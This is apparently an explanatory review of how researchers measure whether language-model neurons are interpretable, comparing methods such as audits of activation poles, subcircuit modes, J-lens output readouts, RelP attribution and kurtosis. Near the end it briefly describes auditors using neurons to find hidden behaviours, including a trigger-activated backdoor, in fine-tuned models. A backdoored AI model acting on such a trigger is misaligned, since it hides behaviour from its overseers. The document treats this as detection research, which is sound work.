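Even the two older results are hard to compare. In GPT-2 XL, 1.7% is about 5,200 neurons, but only about 1,000 to 1,700, depending on the source, had a description that scored 0.8 or more, so a stricter rule cuts the count by two-thirds to four-fifths. The one-layer result is a median score of 0, which means that the rater could not form any hypothesis about at least half of the neurons rated. The median doesn't show how many of the others were easy to interpret.

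### What counts as one job

In Cammarata's audit, about another 7% of poles had two related jobs, and his team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He calls the audit preliminary and names several choices that would change the result, especially how far down the activation range to look. The *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, and a Donald Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata says weak activations usually add related topics like these and seldom make a neuron unintelligible. The count therefore depends on whether related topics, such as ocean liners and steam engines, are treated as one.

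The cutoff can be a percentile or a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation. Suppose a neuron's 10,000 firings follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the strongest is close to 10. The top 10% contains 1,000 firings, down to an activation of 2.3, while only about 70 firings exceed half of the maximum. An unrelated topic that appears at an activation of 3 would count against the neuron under the first rule but be missed under the second. Cammarata prefers to trust each neuron's natural range and is wary of applying one standard to all neurons. That is sensible for studying a particular neuron, but it makes a percentage hard for others to reproduce.

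Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Many of those neurons would do something different at each pole, so a procedure that allows one description per neuron, as OpenAI's did, would miss half of what they do.

The word "related" leaves the most room for judgement. Cammarata found that about 97% of cases in the sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. But people who are told that a neuron responds to two things can often think of a connection between them. Researchers could measure how much this inflates the figure by giving the same judges random pairs of topics and counting how many they call related. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim but has not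 yet published the results.

Cammarata himself puts little weight on the number. He restored it to the essay because early readers felt lost without one, but he thinks learning why things share a neuron matters more.

### How Goodfire groups firings into modes

Tigges and colleagues check whether the network handles a neuron's firings in the same way, so they don't have to decide whether two topics are related. The earlier neurons that drove a firing and the later neurons that used it form a subcircuit. The researchers identify each subcircuit's function and cluster similar subcircuits into modes.

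Suppose the recipe neuron fires on bread recipes, soup recipes and court rulings. If the same ingredient neurons drive the bread and soup firings, and the same cooking-verb neurons respond to them, those firings belong to one mode, even though the texts differ. The firings on court rulings would have other causes and effects, so they would form a second mode. An analyst who clustered the texts by subject might have counted bread, soup and court rulings as three roles.

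A neuron with several modes can still count as simple if one mode has far more causal influence than the rest. This is reasonable for summarising what the neuron usually does. But if the tornado mode of the Colorado neuron accounted for 3% of its total effect, a researcher who wanted to know why the model had mentioned a tornado would still need to know about that mode. Harmful behaviour is often rare, so weighting modes by their usual influence could hide the ones that safety researchers most want to find.

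The number of modes also depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to be clustered together. A loose enough threshold would give every neuron one mode. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines in their study of neuron computations. A random direction mixes neurons, and different neurons dominate on different tokens, so its firings should have many different causes. If the procedure still found only one or two modes for random directions, the low counts for real neurons would reflect the clustering.

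However, random directions are a fairly easy standard to beat. The layer's nonlinear function sets neurons apart from random directions, so a neuron should look simpler than a random direction even if some other set of directions is simpler than the neurons. SAE features from the same layer would be a more demanding comparison.

### Testing descriptions as predictions

Goodfire's descriptions come from AI research agents that run experiments on the neurons. Tigges and colleagues test a description by giving it to a separate judge model, which predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage. The judge was 95% accurate at telling passages where the neuron fired from random text.

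Random passages are easy negatives, and 95% accuracy can also mean many false alarms when firings are rare. If the judge makes errors equally often on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, the share of its positive predictions that are correct is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.02 .$$

The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons. But a 95% score on this test doesn't mean someone could use the description to find the neuron's firings in a large corpus.

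The simulation test is harder. The judge predicts the activation at each token, and the researchers measure how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these predictions repair. If $L$ is the model's loss, the score has the form

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}},$$

where $L_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the loss after the greatest repair that the test allows. The result was 73%. Suppose that ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and that the best possible repair would remove 0.008 of this. A score of 73% then means that the simulation removed 0.0058, or 58% of the whole damage. Readers therefore need the ceiling as well as the percentage.

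This is a better test than the correlations behind most of the 2023 scores, because it gives more weight to errors that make the model's predictions worse. But the 73% applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that they could describe stronger firings more precisely, so the score would probably be lower over the full range. The result also depends on the choice of texts, as testingthewaters objected.

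### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by its output vector instead of the texts that activate it. They read this vector with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The J in the name stands for Jacobian, a table of slopes that records how small changes at one point in a calculation affect a later point. For layer $\ell$, the lens averages the Jacobians from many token positions into one matrix, $\bar{J}_\ell$. The product

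$$\bar{J}_\ell \, w_{\text{out}}$$

then estimates how the neuron's contribution will influence what the model says after later layers have processed it. Multiplying $w_{\text{out}}$ directly by the vocabulary matrix would ignore those layers.

By this test, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. A neuron that failed the test would add, for example, both "recipe" and "court" to the residual stream every time it fired, and later layers would have to filter out the irrelevant one.

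Passing the test doesn't mean a neuron always has the same meaning. Because $w_{\text{out}}$ is fixed, the activation can only change the vector's length or reverse it. If the vector represents one concept and its reverse represents another, the neuron has two meanings, but its output can never represent both at once.

A single pole can also be active in unrelated contexts. The "John" neuron passes because it adds the same name for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel author. But someone who used it to detect discussions of hacking would get false positives from text about the Bible.

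The same output can also have different effects, because later neurons respond to the whole residual stream. Suppose a later neuron's activation is $\text{ReLU}(z - 3)$. If $z$ is 0, adding 2 does nothing, but if $z$ is already 2, adding 2 gives an activation of 1. The J-lens averages over many contexts, so it can miss an effect that occurs in only a few.

The lens may also be poorly suited to detecting some contributions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts a model can report make up a small part of its processing, and that far more of it is automatic. If a neuron promoted "John" and also helped track sentence length, the readout might contain only the name. Ayonrinde and Lindsey point out that some token positions also have very noisy slopes, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and mostly discards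 the groups that give poor readouts. It still produces one matrix per layer, so Shone and Dunlap could repeat their test with it to see whether the 1% figure changes.

The "John" neuron would be classified differently under the different rules. It looks polysemantic to someone who judges by inputs, because its top texts have no obvious common subject. Shone and Dunlap's test finds one concept. Goodfire's method might find one mode or two, depending on how much weight the clustering gives to the firings' different causes and how much to their similar effect. Percentages based on these rules can therefore differ without contradicting one another.

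Shone and Dunlap's 1% is also a share of cases, not of neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic. They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which is a better reason to take neurons seriously. Earlier work had suggested that models represent concepts differently from layer to layer, which would have made it hard to relate a neuron in one layer to one in the next.

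### Comparing neurons with SAE features

SAE features are the main alternative to neurons, and early comparisons favoured the features. Arora and colleagues found that this advantage came from using MLP outputs in place of the neurons' own activations and from the method of estimating which units matter.

They compared the units on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentence openings from each of four sentence types to choose a circuit and another 40 pairs to test it. Their measure, $m$, is the difference between the scores the model gives to the correct and incorrect verb forms. They kept the circuit running, fixed the other units at their averages, and calculated

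$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all units averaged})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{all units averaged})}.$$

If the whole model scores the correct verb 5 points above the incorrect one, the circuit alone scores it 4.5 points above, and the fully averaged model scores the two equally, the faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed, so its ideal value is 0. Using activations made circuits a hundred times smaller, which closed most of the gap with SAEs.

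Better attribution closed the rest of the gap. Ablating every neuron separately would take too long, so researchers usually estimate a neuron's effect from slopes. The simplest estimate multiplies a value by the slope of the output at that value, but this can fail badly. At an input of −1.28, for example, Swish returns −0.28, but its curve is flat there, so the slope and the estimate are both zero.

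Integrated Gradients, the usual remedy, averages the slope over several points between two inputs. Its estimates can be noisy in deep networks, and each point requires a separate backward pass through the model. Arora and colleagues used ten points. Their alternative, RelP, treats Swish as its input $z$ times a factor $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and holds that factor constant. At $z = -1.28$ the factor is about 0.22, so the estimate is $-1.28 \times 0.22 \approx -0.28$, which equals Swish's full output.

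RelP also halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two values, as it does in a gated neuron. In $3 \times 2 = 6$, each factor would otherwise receive credit for the whole 6, giving a total of 12. Halving gives each factor 3, so the credits add up to the output.

With one backward pass of RelP, Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as small as circuits made of SAE features. They ran the final tests on the original model, so RelP's approximations could not inflate the circuits' scores. They even let the SAE circuits include an error term for the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reproduce, a term that neuron circuits don't need.

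This removes one argument for preferring SAEs, but subject–verb agreement is a simple task with rigid test sentences. The SAEs were also ready-made, with eight times the width of the representations they reconstruct, and other SAEs might do better. The researchers also found support for the same conclusions in two Gemma models.

All 200 neurons in a small circuit could still be unintelligible. Arora and colleagues examined meaning in a separate experiment, asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers strengthened or weakened each group, five of the six changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made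 the model name the capital of a different state. In most of their 50 questions, changing a single neuron from the group for naming a capital could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

These are convincing cases of neurons with a clear role. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of those the method found, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

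### Detecting harmful text

Incomplete descriptions can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap tested whether they could choose neurons that detect harmful text without training anything on labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts.

The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, which is good evidence that neurons contribute something beyond the words in their descriptions. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits the finding that even good descriptions leave out part of what a neuron does, although a classifier would have an advantage anyway because it can learn from the particular kind of text in the test.

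Neurons did better at changing behaviour. Their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. One such behaviour was a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a trigger. To look for hidden behaviours, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after the extra training.

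The detector results don't require most neurons to be interpretable. If only 1.7% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were interpretable, an agent would still have about 7,800 to choose from, which could be plenty for a detector. The results therefore don't show whether the low or high estimates are right, but they make the question less important for some practical uses.

### Different models or different methods?

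Models have changed in ways that could make their neurons easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may let a network represent more features while keeping its activations sparse, and that mixture-of-experts models enforce sparsity directly. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an image network, and showed that architecture can make a large difference even when the size and training data stay the same.

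The one-layer model from 2023 may have been an especially unfavourable case. Bricken and colleagues explain why a network with few neurons could gain by mixing concepts. Imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two. The average losses are

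$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69 ,$$

so training would favour the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues expected language models in general to have this tendency. The mixed neuron promotes two unrelated tokens whenever it fires, which is the kind of case that Shone and Dunlap rarely found. Either the tendency is weaker in larger models or the J-lens misses many of the mixtures.

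The scoring method also appears to affect the estimates. NeuronScope scored descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B neurons with a correlation similar to OpenAI's and got averages of 0.33–0.46 before revising the descriptions. These averages are well above the 0.147 reported for one layer of GPT-2 XL, though the explainers and test texts also differed. They are still far below what one would expect if a short description fully captured 90% of the neurons. This middling result, from a newer model judged in roughly the old way, suggests that the changes in model and method both contribute to the gap between estimates.

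Researchers could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model by applying each method to each model. If Cammarata's audit also found that 90% of the poles in GPT-2 XL have one main job, neurons were never as hard to interpret as the 2023 figures suggested. If it found 10%, most of the improvement would be in the models. Scoring Qwen3-32B with OpenAI's original procedure would be the reverse test. The judges in both audits should not know which model a neuron comes from or whether it is a real neuron or a random direction.

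A measure that needs no judge would also help. Avrahamy and colleagues project each neuron's weights onto the model's vocabulary and report that the resulting values have high kurtosis for neurons with one coherent concept. Kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers, and it is 3 for a normal distribution. Researchers could calculate it for every neuron in an old and a new model without choosing any texts or activation cutoffs.

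But kurtosis measures how concentrated a neuron's vocabulary scores are, not whether the top words belong together. Suppose a neuron's scores for 50,000 tokens follow a standard normal distribution, except that ten words about cooking each score 20. The kurtosis is about 30. If ten words about courts also score 20, it rises to about 50, although the neuron now promotes words about two unrelated subjects. Someone would still have to read the top words to decide whether they share a subject.
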